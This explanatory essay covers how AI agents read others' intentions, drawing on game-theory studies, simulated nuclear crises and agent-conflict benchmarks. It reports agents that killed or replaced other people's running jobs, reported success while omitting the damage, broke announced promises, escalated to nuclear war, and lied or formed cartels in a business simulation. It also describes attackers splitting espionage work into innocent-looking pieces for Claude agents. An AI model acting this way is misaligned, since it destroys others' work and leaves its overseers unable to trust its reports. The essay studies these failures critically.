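With forgiveness, players return to cooperating after an average of three defections, including the original slip. Against a player that always defects, the generous player cooperates one time in three and gets nothing, so it averages about 0.67 instead of 1, and the defector earns more than twice as much as it would against tit-for-tat. Generosity is therefore a good policy if most harm is accidental, but it does badly if saboteurs are common.

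### Working out why the other player defected

Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random, so it pardons a saboteur as often as it pardons an honest mistake. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that first works out what sort of player it is dealing with. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator, and it chooses the action that makes this sum as large as possible:

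U = own payoff + B × the other player's payoff.

B is the agent's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the other player follows this same rule. It has the same role as α in the earlier formula for an agent's attitude, but it can't be negative, so a Bayesian Reciprocator that meets a selfish player becomes indifferent to it but never hostile.

In one of the researchers' example games, a player can give up 1 point to give the other player 3. A reciprocator gives if 3B is greater than 1, where B is the probability it assigns to the other player being a reciprocator, so B must be above one third. In their simulations, B starts at 0.5, and when the only other types are selfish and altruistic players, the reciprocator splits the remaining probability equally between them. Suppose Alice and Bob are both reciprocators, they take turns, and each slips 5% of the time. Bob means to give but keeps his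 point by mistake. Alice's belief that he is a reciprocator falls from 50% to 9%, because a selfish player would nearly always have kept the point. Her belief is now below one third, so she gives him nothing on her turn.

A tit-for-tat player in Bob's place would now retaliate. Bob instead considers that Alice has just seen him keep his point. An altruist would probably have given anyway, but a reciprocator would refuse, as would a selfish player. His belief that she is a reciprocator therefore rises from 50% to 66%, and he gives. This brings Alice's belief about him back to 50%, so she gives too. The quarrel ends after one refusal on each side because Bob understood that his own slip had caused her refusal. The Rust agent likewise needs to recognize when its own actions have caused its watchdog's reaction.

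Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated populations where successful strategies spread. In varied games with nine rounds per pair, it outcompeted selfish players as long as the error rate was below 30%. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation among simpler strategies, including both forms of tit-for-tat, broke down once the error rate passed 10%, while the Bayesian Reciprocator withstood error rates two to three times as high. It became more forgiving as it grew surer of its partner, so early mistakes did more damage than late ones.

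It did badly when each pair played only one or two rounds, which gave it too little time to learn. Errors of perception also hurt it. In games where players met only once but could watch one another, selfish players won out when 7.5% or more of the observations were wrong. The model also assumes that both players believe they have seen the same events, as Alice and Bob have, but two agents on a server often haven't.

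### Language models in repeated games

Language models can play these games from a written description of the payoffs and the earlier rounds. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated ever after. GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the researchers told it in advance that the partner would defect only once, it defected in every round. Defecting earned it the most points because the partner never retaliated, so its refusal to forgive doesn't show that it misread the partner. But when they gave it an innocent explanation for the defection, a single sentence saying that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it was cooperating again by round 3.

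The researchers also tested GPT-4 in a different game, about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to see football or ballet. Its partner alternated between the two. GPT-4 stuck to its own favourite when it only had to choose, but began to alternate from round 6 when it had to predict its partner's move first. The researchers didn't ask for predictions in the prisoner's dilemma, so the experiment doesn't show whether prediction makes a model more forgiving. GPT-4 also had to answer with a single letter, whereas current models routinely reason in writing before they answer.

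Later results are more varied. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), citing one earlier study, reports that language models generally play something like tit-for-tat, rarely defecting first but retaliating when the other player does. Two such players would be vulnerable to long feuds after a single mistake. Payne reports that in tournaments he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran in 2025, covering nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which proved disastrous against hostile opponents, while Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly. The models differed enough that an agent couldn't safely predict one company's model from its experience of another's.

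Anthropic had copies of an agent play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their total reward, even though a copy of oneself should be easier to predict. If copies always choose alike, none can earn the 5 points for defecting against a cooperator. They can only get 3 points each by cooperating or 1 point each by defecting, so an agent that recognized this would cooperate. Perhaps each agent expected to be the only one to defect, or perhaps each foresaw the others' defection and tried to protect itself. Anthropic describes the result in one sentence and doesn't say how many rounds the agents played or when they defected, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

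### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne tested foresight over longer conflicts, in a tournament of 21 games and 329 turns where GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next action, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. They chose from 30 options described only in words, which Payne had scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

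In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were wrong by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points and Gemini overestimated it by 55, while Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. GPT-5.2 also read motives too charitably. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", but Payne interprets it as a deliberate strategy.

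The forecasts failed badly when an opponent's circumstances changed. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them, but under a deadline it escalated sharply and won 75%. In one game with a deadline, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of backing down and predicted a conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. Gemini should have considered what an opponent with GPT-5.2's goals would do when facing permanent defeat.

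Payne's simulation also included accidents, in which it occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. In several passages Payne quotes, the models looked for ways to exploit the accident instead of explaining it. Gemini, for example, planned to "leverage this 'madman' perception" that its accident had created.

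Aggressive moves seldom made opponents back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, ranging from signals to strikes, for which he could see the opponent's reply. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of these actions, and after only 18% of those that involved using nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing.

Escalation wasn't inevitable, though. In a scenario about protecting an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of all-out nuclear attack in a 16-turn game, but two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In another game, Claude recognised the security dilemma, in which "rational defensive actions appear as aggressive preparations to the other side", and chose to de-escalate.

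We can't infer from these results how often AI agents would escalate in ordinary work. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and they encouraged conflict. The instructions gave one leader a risk-tolerant style, and some scenarios presented an opportunity that might not come again. Every game ended with a winner, so a model that made concessions helped its opponent win, whereas a coding agent can usually stop and ask someone. Each pair of models played a given scenario only once, and only particular scenarios had deadlines, so it is hard to separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

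The crises also don't show what foresight contributes. Payne required every model to make a forecast on every turn, so there is no comparison group without forecasts, and we can't know whether the models would have thought about their opponents unprompted. The reasons the models stated may not be what produced their choices. The games also provide little evidence about hostility, because they were close to the direct contests in which hostile and indifferent players behave alike.

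## Why recognising a conflict does not ensure restraint

Suppose the Rust agent correctly works out that another agent is migrating the same program to TypeScript, means it no harm, and will reinstall the TypeScript version whenever the Rust one appears. The Rust agent could then propose that both agents ask their users which language to use, or it could decide that only a lockout will keep Rust on the server. In either case, it would get full marks on a test that only required it to explain the situation.

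### Predicting a partner and responding to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. They argue that most tests of language models measure only the literal kind. A person who can predict what a colleague will do usually takes this into account when acting, but we can't assume that a language model does the same.

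To measure literal theory of mind, let a₁ to a_T be the other agent's actions over T rounds, and â₁ to â_T the predicted ones. The loss, or size of the error, is

L_literal = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T)).

Here φ picks out what the test is about, such as the actions themselves or the goals behind them, and D measures the distance between the truth and the prediction. For single moves, D can simply be the percentage of wrong guesses. The functional measure compares rewards instead:

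Δ_functional = (r*₁ − r₁) + … + (r*_T − r_T).

The agent receives r_t in round t, and r*_t is what it would have received from the best response to this partner. The agent's regret is the sum of r*_t − r_t over all rounds.

Riemer and colleagues first tested models against a partner that made the same move in all 100 rounds of rock–paper–scissors. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always chose rock, a player that noticed could win almost every round with paper. Choosing at random would average 0 points a round, 1 below the best play. The researchers also calculated what each model would have lost if it had played the best response to its own predictions.

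| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round | Points lost if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B (separate test) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 70B nearly always predicted its partner's move correctly but played hardly better than chance. Choosing the three moves equally often is safe against an expert, but it misses nearly all the available points against a partner that always plays rock.

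Llama 3 70B still lost 0.24 points a round when the researchers told it which move its partner was about to make, and 0.15 when they also urged it to maximise its reward. The simple learning program lost only 0.08, although it had to discover both the partner's habits and the payoffs for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a long record of past rounds seems to have contributed to Llama 3's losses, which fell from 0.77 to 0.21 points a round when the record was removed. But removing it in rock–paper–scissors made the model play much worse.

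The DeepSeek model, which was trained in step-by-step reasoning, reversed the pattern: it was better at playing than at predicting. It did less well in the prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner, where it correctly predicted 89% of the partner's moves but lost about 19 times as many points as the simple program. A player can predict tit-for-tat correctly and still do badly, because tit-for-tat copies the player's previous move. A player that always defects can correctly predict defection in every round after the first without realising that it is the cause. Similarly, an agent that keeps attacking a rival may be right to expect attacks in return without realising that it is provoking them.

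Even perfect functional theory of mind would not guarantee restraint, because Riemer and colleagues measure it only by the agent's own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gets more reward against a partner that always makes the same move, so their measure counts cooperating with such a partner as a mistake. A Rust agent rewarded only for a working Rust backend could lock its rival out and have zero regret by this measure. Riemer and colleagues recognise that people won't want an agent to exploit them, and they support guardrails for adversarial relationships.

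### Whether newer models have closed the gap

*Agentic Large Language Models* uses the term "knowing-doing gap" for the difference between what a model predicts and how it acts. Some open models still had this gap in 2026. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in several games. In one game, the models repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent that played each of its own two actions a fixed proportion of the time. The researchers used probes, like those Wu and Shi used to look for malice, to estimate each model's belief about the opponent from the model's internal activity.

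Playing the best response to the belief in a model's internal activity would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B's choices covered only 34% of the distance between random and optimal play, and acting on its internal belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. When the researchers directly shifted the models' internal beliefs in two-action games, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

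These models had to answer with a single letter, so they had little room to work out the consequences of their beliefs. Written reasoning can help, but not always. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma games of *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), reasoning helped models identify their opponent and choose better actions, except against tit-for-tat. In one round that the study traced in detail, the reasoning about the opponent branched out, while the steps leading to the action developed separately.

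*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) reported quite different results for a more capable model, GPT-5.4. The model played hide-and-seek with two hiding places against simulated opponents that tried to anticipate its moves, and the researchers tested it on 54 decisions from recorded games. When GPT-5.4 had to estimate what its opponent expected it to do, it chose the best action in 36 of them (66.7%). When the researchers supplied the correct belief, it chose the best action in 52 (96.3%). In a separate test, its own estimates of the opponent's belief were less accurate than always giving the same middling guess.

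GPT-5.4 could therefore use a correct belief almost every time, but it mainly had difficulty forming one. This is good evidence that a frontier model had nearly closed the gap between belief and action by 2026, at least in a very simple game. In that game, any forecast on the right side of 50% leads to the best action, so GPT-5.4 didn't need a precise estimate. The game also gave players no opportunity for restraint, because one player can win a round only if the other loses it.

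### Colliding with a task that is already running

Restraint matters when an agent can finish its own task by damaging someone else's. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 268 such situations. In each, a program is already doing useful work when the agent receives a task that needs something the program is using. The agent is technically able to stop the program, but nobody has told it who owns the program or whether it may interfere.

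Some of the conflicts are about capacity. If the running program uses C_A of a resource, the new task needs C_B, and the machine has C_R in total, they collide when

C_A + C_B > C_R.

Other conflicts involve something only one task can hold, such as a file lock or a network port. Most of the cases concern computer resources, but 20 concern everyday matters such as room bookings and family calendars.

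The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol build the cases, then checked each by running it. The new task had to succeed when the resource was free, fail or fall short while the existing program held it, and succeed again after the program released it. This confirmed that the existing program was the obstacle. A health check tested whether the existing program still worked after the agent finished.

The experiment covered 17 models from six families, including GPT-5.5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and several versions of Qwen. Each model ran in one or more of three harnesses (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode), giving 30 combinations of model and harness. In the default condition, the agents received no extra instruction about other people's work.

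In 44.5% of default runs, the agent's task succeeded and the existing program failed its health check. Xie, Li and colleagues also used a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to judge from the full record of each run whether the agent had deliberately interfered. It classified 57.1% of runs as deliberate interference, a higher figure partly because it includes failed attempts. The researchers checked 50 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 98%, though Qwen3.8-27B was also one of the models under test.

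Interference rates ranged from 31.6% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 70.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both running in Claude Code. The kind of conflict mattered more. Agents interfered in 84% of runs where two tasks needed the same exclusive name or place, such as a port or file path, but in only 27.3% where sharing would just have slowed the work. An exclusive resource leaves fewer ways to proceed without displacing somebody, though the agent could still stop and report the problem.

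### Conflicts that agents recognised and overrode

The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of default runs. Recognition counted only if an agent connected what it saw to the conflict, rather than just repeating an error message. Agents deliberately interfered in 68.5% of the runs where they recognised the conflict and in 36.1% of those where they did not. Of all the runs with deliberate interference, 77.7% included recognition.

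| Out of 100 default runs | Interfered deliberately | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the conflict | 44 | 20 |
| Did not explicitly recognise it | 13 | 23 |

Failure to notice the conflict can therefore explain less than a quarter of the deliberate interference. But the figures don't show that noticing a conflict makes an agent more aggressive. An agent usually has to identify a program before stopping it, so recognition and interference tend to occur together. An agent that happens to choose a harmless method may never discover the conflict.

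An agent can also recognise a conflict without understanding who is on the other side. One agent running on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B attributed a shortage of memory to "stale GPU allocations", then identified two training jobs as the cause and killed both. Another, running on GLM-5.3, needed the file that a live audio recorder was writing to. It saw that the file had grown, but described it as a stale placeholder and replaced it. Some of the 44 runs in the table could therefore still involve a misreading, because an agent may know that a program is in the way but wrongly think that nobody needs it.

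GPT-5.6 Sol had less excuse when it shut down a language-model server to free memory on a graphics processor for training a model. The server was holding most of the memory, and the agent had described it as "intentionally idle", which suggests it understood that somebody wanted the server to stay available. In its final message, the agent reported that training was running but did not mention the server.

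Xie, Li and colleagues also repeated the runs with an added instruction. In one version, they told the agent that the environment was shared and asked it to avoid affecting existing work. In the other, they told it that the environment was isolated and authorised it to stop local programs if necessary. With either instruction, the rate at which agents recognised a conflict changed by little more than one percentage point. Deliberate interference fell by 6.9 points with the protective instruction and rose by 7.7 points with the permissive one. The instructions therefore changed what agents did about a conflict far more than whether they noticed it.

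However, this test did not measure restraint alone, because the words "shared" and "isolated" also indicate whether anyone else is likely to suffer, which may have changed the agents' estimates of the harm. Agents given the protective instruction still interfered deliberately in 49.9% of runs. This result is more telling because those agents knew that others might be using the machine and that they should leave existing work alone.

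### Telling the user is not waiting for permission

An agent can be honest about a conflict and still take the decision away from the people affected. For example, it might write, "Another job is using the processor, so I'm stopping it," and stop the job immediately. The message lets the user try to repair the damage, but it comes too late for the user to prevent it.

In ClashBench's default runs where the agent told the user about the conflict, it interfered before the user could decide in 65.6% and stopped to leave the decision to the user in only 19.4%. Both groups of runs would comply with a transparency rule that required agents to report conflicts. To protect the existing program, a rule would have to make the agent wait for the user's decision.

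ClashBench may have made waiting less attractive than it is in ordinary work. The tools ran without asking for approval, so an agent that wanted the user to decide generally had to end its run with the task unfinished, whereas in an office somebody might reply within a few minutes. But the test counted stopping as a good outcome and didn't tell the agents to finish regardless of the consequences.

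Even a user's permission may not be enough, because the user who wants the new task may not own the old one. Neither the Rust agent nor the person who asked for Rust can authorise destroying the TypeScript agent's work. An agent that doesn't know who owns a program has reason to ask its user before doing anything, because the user may be able to find out.

Many agents also left the conflict out of their final message. Across the three conditions, the researchers examined runs in which the agent had deliberately interfered, completed its task and broken the existing program. In 31.9% of them, the final message reported success but mentioned neither the conflict nor the interference. Xie, Li and colleagues call this "deceptive concealment", but their criteria don't require evidence that the agent meant to deceive anyone. A model that summarises only the work it was asked to do could produce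 the same omission, and the owner of the broken program would be just as uninformed.

### Describing harm as temporary or routine

Some agents described their actions in harmless-sounding terms. One found that another process held a lock on a Git repository, a store of code and its history. "Let me clear the lock file and try again," it wrote, and deleted the lock. The lock was meant to keep two programs from changing the repository at the same time. Creating a new lock file later would be easy, but it would not undo any damage from simultaneous changes.

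In another run, GLM-5.3 needed processor time, so it suspended the programs that were using it and resumed them later. It called this "less destructive" than killing them. That was true, as it usually is, but the comparison left out the option of leaving the programs running. Resuming a program doesn't recover the time it lost, and its owner may have needed the result by a deadline.

Playing a leader in one of Payne's simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 used the same kind of language for far greater harm. It chose all-out nuclear war while describing it as "controlled" and "limited".

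Xie, Li and colleagues suggest that agents can justify interference more easily when it looks reversible. They base this on individual runs and did not count how often it happened. Describing an action as reversible might influence the agent's choice, or the agent might choose the action first and then find a mild way to describe it. In the second case, teaching agents to describe their actions more accurately would improve their reports but not their behaviour.

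### Would better inference be enough?

The best argument for concentrating on inference is that GPT-5.4 acted well once it had the right belief. Anthropic's migrating agents also tended to make peace after they recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions. The ClashBench agents' apparent lack of restraint could also be explained as a failure to infer what their own users wanted, since users would rarely want an agent to break a colleague's work.

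That may explain some default runs, but it can't easily explain why agents interfered in half the runs where they were instructed to protect existing work. Better inference also makes an agent more effective at whatever it has decided to do. For example, the Opus 4.6 agent that disguised its Rust program had correctly predicted how its rival's monitor would react.

An agent may harm another because it underestimates the harm or because it gives the harm too little weight. Suppose an agent puts weight α on another's result and goes ahead if its own net benefit is greater than αh, where h is the harm to the other. To use invented figures, let α be 0.5 and the net benefit of stopping a colleague's job be 2. If the agent correctly estimates the harm at 10, then αh is 5 and it leaves the job alone. If it mistakes the job for an abandoned one and estimates the harm at 2, then αh is 1 and it stops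 the job. Telling it whose job this is would correct the mistake. If α is zero, the agent stops the job however large the harm is, so the same information would not change its decision.

Other failures may fall between these two. Anthropic's models knew in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but were not disposed to act on this unprompted. Similarly, an agent might correctly say, if asked, who its next command would harm, but never consider this while it works. A reminder at the right moment might help such an agent, though more knowledge would not.

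The remedies therefore depend on the cause. An agent that mistakes live work for abandoned files needs clearer labels on that work, or a way to reach its owner. One that understands the harm and goes ahead anyway needs either different priorities, which may have to come from training, or a technical limit on what it can do. Taking away an agent's power to stop other people's programs prevents the harm whatever the agent's reason for acting, but a person then has to clear away programs that really have crashed or been abandoned.

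## How agents can check a reading and settle the conflict

In the deployment example, the Rust agent can't get its estimate of hostility below 25%, no matter how many times it sees the TypeScript agent overwrite its program, because a rival and a saboteur would both keep overwriting it. It could look for better clues, but those take time to find and may have innocent explanations. Asking takes one message, and the answer may reveal the instruction the TypeScript agent received, which is what the Rust agent is trying to infer. The TypeScript agent may also not know that a conflict exists. A message can tell it, even if it doesn't reply, whereas inference by the Rust agent can't.

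### What to ask, and whom

The Rust agent first has to make itself known, preferably somewhere the other agent will look before its next installation. It should then say what its task is and who assigned it, and ask the other agent for the same information. It might write: "I'm moving this backend to Rust for the payments team. I reinstalled it at 14:10 and 14:40, and I've now stopped. What were you asked to do, and by whom?" Naming the team gives the other agent something to check. Admitting to the reinstallations tells the other agent why its builds kept disappearing, which it may have taken for an attack.

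While it waits, the Rust agent should stop doing anything it can't undo, such as deleting files or disabling accounts. It can still build and test the Rust version in its own directory, so waiting needn't delay its work much. A friendly message would be hard to believe if the sender's watchdog kept deleting builds.

If the two tasks are incompatible, the agents have to refer the conflict to someone with authority over both, such as the owner of the backend. That person needs to see both instructions, what is installed now, and what each agent has changed. If the agents can't find an owner, they can at least put their two users in touch.

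### What happened when coding agents could talk

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much communication helps when two users want different changes to the same code. In a simplified example, one user wants a list sort to ignore capitalization, and another wants an option to sort in descending order. Each user's agent rewrites the same line, and neither version does what the other user asked.

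The researchers call such pairs of tasks contradictory, but unlike the three migrations, their goals are compatible. One program can always satisfy both requests, which ought to favour communication. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 of these pairs. The figures below show how much text the agents read and wrote, relative to a single agent doing both tasks.

| Set-up | Both requests satisfied | Relative cost |
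|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 |
| Two agents, each told that the other exists | 26% | 1.14 |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 1.42 |
| Two agents that exchange messages at checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 |
| Two agents, each given the other's task and told to solve both | 56% | 2.74 |
| Two agents working one after the other | 54% | 1.18 |

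Knowing about the other agent, or being able to write to it through a shared file, made no statistically detectable difference. Giving each agent its own inbox and asking for checkpoints significantly raised the success rate, to 32%, but cost more than twice as much as using a single agent.

The agents discussed the code in dispute in 88% of conversations and reached a concrete agreement about it in 59%. But about a third of messages were never read, and recipients saw only 21–23% before they began editing, because they checked for messages mainly at the start and end of a turn. The Rust agent therefore needs a reply, or some other sign that the TypeScript agent has read its message, before it can assume the message worked.

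Agents did much better when they knew each other's exact task. In 85% of those conversations they agreed who would own the disputed code, and runs with an agreed owner succeeded 61% of the time, versus 29% for the rest. However, the researchers had also told these agents to solve both problems together, which changed their goal as well as their knowledge. An agent pursuing only its own task might ignore its rival's instruction even if it knew it.

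An agent can see what another agent did and still misjudge why. When agents worked in turn and could read the history of edits, they overwrote their predecessor's work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% when they saw only the current code. Based on the transcripts, Mediratta and colleagues suggest that agents with the history often compared the earlier edits with their own task, took them for mistaken attempts at it, and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes built on the same code as if it were an established part of the program.

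### When a stated intention is believable

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, doesn't bind the sender and can't be enforced. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the standard result that such messages can be informative when the two sides' interests are aligned enough, but may otherwise carry no information.

The lockout game from the discussion of escalation shows why, because each agent in that game prefers peace to winning. Suppose the Rust agent promises to hold back, and the TypeScript agent believes it and does the same. The Rust agent then gets a payoff of 3 for keeping its promise and 2 for breaking it, so it has a reason to keep it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would get 3 for keeping the same promise and 5 for breaking it.

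Even in the lockout game, the promise to hold back is weak evidence that an agent will do it. An agent that is too frightened to hold back still wants its rival to hold back, because it earns 2 by attacking alone and 1 if both attack. It would therefore make the same promise as an agent that meant it.

Giving something up can make a message more convincing, provided that an insincere sender would lose more than a sincere one. If being trusted is worth G to a peaceful agent and H to a hostile one, an action distinguishes them when the peaceful agent would lose less than G by taking it and the hostile agent would lose more than H. Removing a watchdog might do this, because a peaceful agent would lose some protection that it hopes not to need, while a saboteur would lose its means of attack.

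The recipient can also check a statement, for example by looking up the request that the other agent cites or asking the user it names. It has to check a promise later, against what the other agent does. *CooperBench* (2026), which tested coding agents as teammates, found that they struggled to honour their commitments even after sharing their plans. *AECP* (2026) describes a protocol that records what each agent has promised and compares the agent's code with that record.

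A sincere agent may also promise something it can't do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that are defective from the start because of how the agent is deployed. For instance, an agent that keeps no memory between sessions might honestly promise to leave the server alone next week, then start next week's session with no record of the promise. It also can't guarantee that its user won't start another agent with the same instruction.

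Experiments suggest caution about language models' promises. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models a public announcement and then let them privately choose a different action. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, and most models usually did so without acknowledging in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were not breaking promises they had chosen to make.

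Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this limitation in *When Agents Lie* by having groups of five agents write a private plan, make their own announcement and then act. How often the agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game about diners who split a bill, where each gains by ordering an expensive dish at the others' expense. It broke only 15.3% in a game where the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, and Claude Opus 4.6 broke none there. The difference fits the theory, because nobody gains in the second game by promising more effort than they make.

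An agent can break its announcement without being hostile. In the diners' game, Llama 4 Maverick broke its word in 98.4% of cases, but it did so by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. In groups that mixed models from different companies, some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting gap in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

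### When a hostile agent professes a harmless purpose

A hostile agent has every reason to describe itself as a colleague with a conflicting task. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Rust agent puts the chance of hostility at 25%, and that 95% of agents with a rival task would say "I'm only migrating the backend", as would 90% of hostile agents. Hearing this lowers the estimate only to 24%. If the other agent instead cites a migration request that the Rust agent can confirm with the person who made it, and 90% of rivals but only 10% of hostile agents could do this, the estimate falls from 25% to about 4%.

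People have already exploited AI agents' charitable readings. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude for cyber espionage. The group had Claude break the work into pieces that each had a plausible innocent purpose, then passed these to other Claude agents. An agent that judged only its own request had little reason to refuse.

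The Rust agent can assume in its message that the other agent has a legitimate task, and can pause while it waits for a reply, but it doesn't need to reveal its passwords or where it keeps its backups. It should also put a time limit on the pause, because a saboteur could keep asking for another hour.

### One lying scout and one member who knows better

In Anthropic's experiment, one of four scouts lied. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. The researchers compared the listening model with two simple policies, one that averaged all the reports and one that excluded the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second policy.

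In the experiment with scattered facts, groups made decisions such as whom to hire or which property to buy. A member with a decisive fact had to recognise its importance and argue for it against the apparent consensus. The Mythos 5 groups were right about 85% of the time, and the other models' groups 17–36% of the time. Each model played 400 episodes, so the margin of error is at most about five percentage points, and the gap is too large to be due to chance.

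In both experiments, one source can contradict several others, but the listener should discount that source and the hiring group should believe it. No general level of suspicion achieves both, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the shared facts favour option A by 3 to 1, and one member knows a further fact that favours B by 10 to 1. The shared facts count once however many people repeat them, so the correct odds are 10 to 3 for B. If the group counts three members' support for A as separate evidence, it multiplies 3 × 3 × 3 to get 27 to 1 for A, which leaves A ahead by 27 to 10 after the fact for B is included.

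Now let the group trust everyone less, by raising each ratio to a power w between 0 and 1. The odds become

27^w to 10^w,

which still favour A, whatever the value of w. Trusting everyone more, with w above 1, makes the error worse. In the scout experiment, a listener that gives every report the same lower weight gets exactly the same average as before, because it discounts the honest scouts as much as the liar.

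It helps to ask how each source knows what it claims and whether its earlier claims turned out to be true. If two agents tell the Rust agent that the Go agent planted malicious code, the Rust agent should find out whether both examined the code or both read the same forged label. Anthropic points out that human institutions make trust conditional in this way. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness.

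People make the same mistake as the less successful groups. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found human groups discuss shared facts much more than facts only one member knows. *BASIS* (2026) tries instructing agents in such tasks to consider what each of the others may know or lack, and not to invent motives or treat disagreement as deception.

Training an agent to resist exploitation can have harmful side effects. According to Anderson, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition between agents. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to help the model resist adversarial agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8.

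### Negotiation, mediation and a fixed procedure

Even when two agents each believe the other has a legitimate task, they still have to divide whatever they both need. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to do this on a simulated power grid with diesel generators and batteries. One agent's goal was to keep costs down, so at the hour in question it preferred to run the generators at 0.6 megawatts and discharge the batteries. The other agent's goal was to keep reserves for an emergency, so it preferred to leave the generators off and charge the batteries. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

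In direct negotiation, the agents exchanged offers and counter-offers. In mediation, a third agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises. The fixed procedure replaced the mediator with a formula that computes a weighted average of the proposed settings:

compromise = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) / (w₁ + w₂).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the agents' current proposals. Both weights start at 1. After that, an agent's weight is the distance from its opening proposal to the last compromise, divided by the distance from its current proposal to that compromise. An agent that halves its distance from the compromise has a weight of 2.

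Suppose one agent first asks for a battery to discharge at 0.3 megawatts and the other asks for it to charge at 0.3, which counts as −0.3. The first compromise is 0. If the first agent then moves to 0.15 and the other doesn't move, a plain average would shift to −0.075, leaving the first agent worse off for conceding. The weighted average is (2 × 0.15 − 0.3) / 3, which is still 0. An agent can therefore concede without shifting the compromise toward an agent that refuses to move.

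Poudel and colleagues ran each method 20 times and scored the outcomes for each agent from 0, the worst possible, to 1, the best.

| Method | Who receives an agent's proposals | One example trial | Cost agent's average score | Reserve agent's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | The other agent | Agreement in 5 rounds | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | The mediator | Agreement in 9 rounds | 0.51 | 0.63 |
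| Fixed procedure | A formula | No agreement in 10 rounds | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening proposals | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the direct negotiation example, the agents left the generators off and discharged the batteries modestly. The cost agent gave way on diesel because the batteries mattered more to its costs. In the fixed procedure example, the reserve agent refused to let the batteries discharge at all and conceded less and less. The formula still produced a result, because the last weighted average takes effect if the agents haven't agreed by the tenth round.

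Direct negotiation consistently reached outcomes that neither agent could improve on without making the other worse off, but these outcomes varied a lot and often favoured one side. With a mediator or a formula, results were more predictable and individual trials were more even, though the agents missed some possible gains. The averages in the table don't show how uneven individual trials were, because trials that favoured one agent offset trials that favoured the other.

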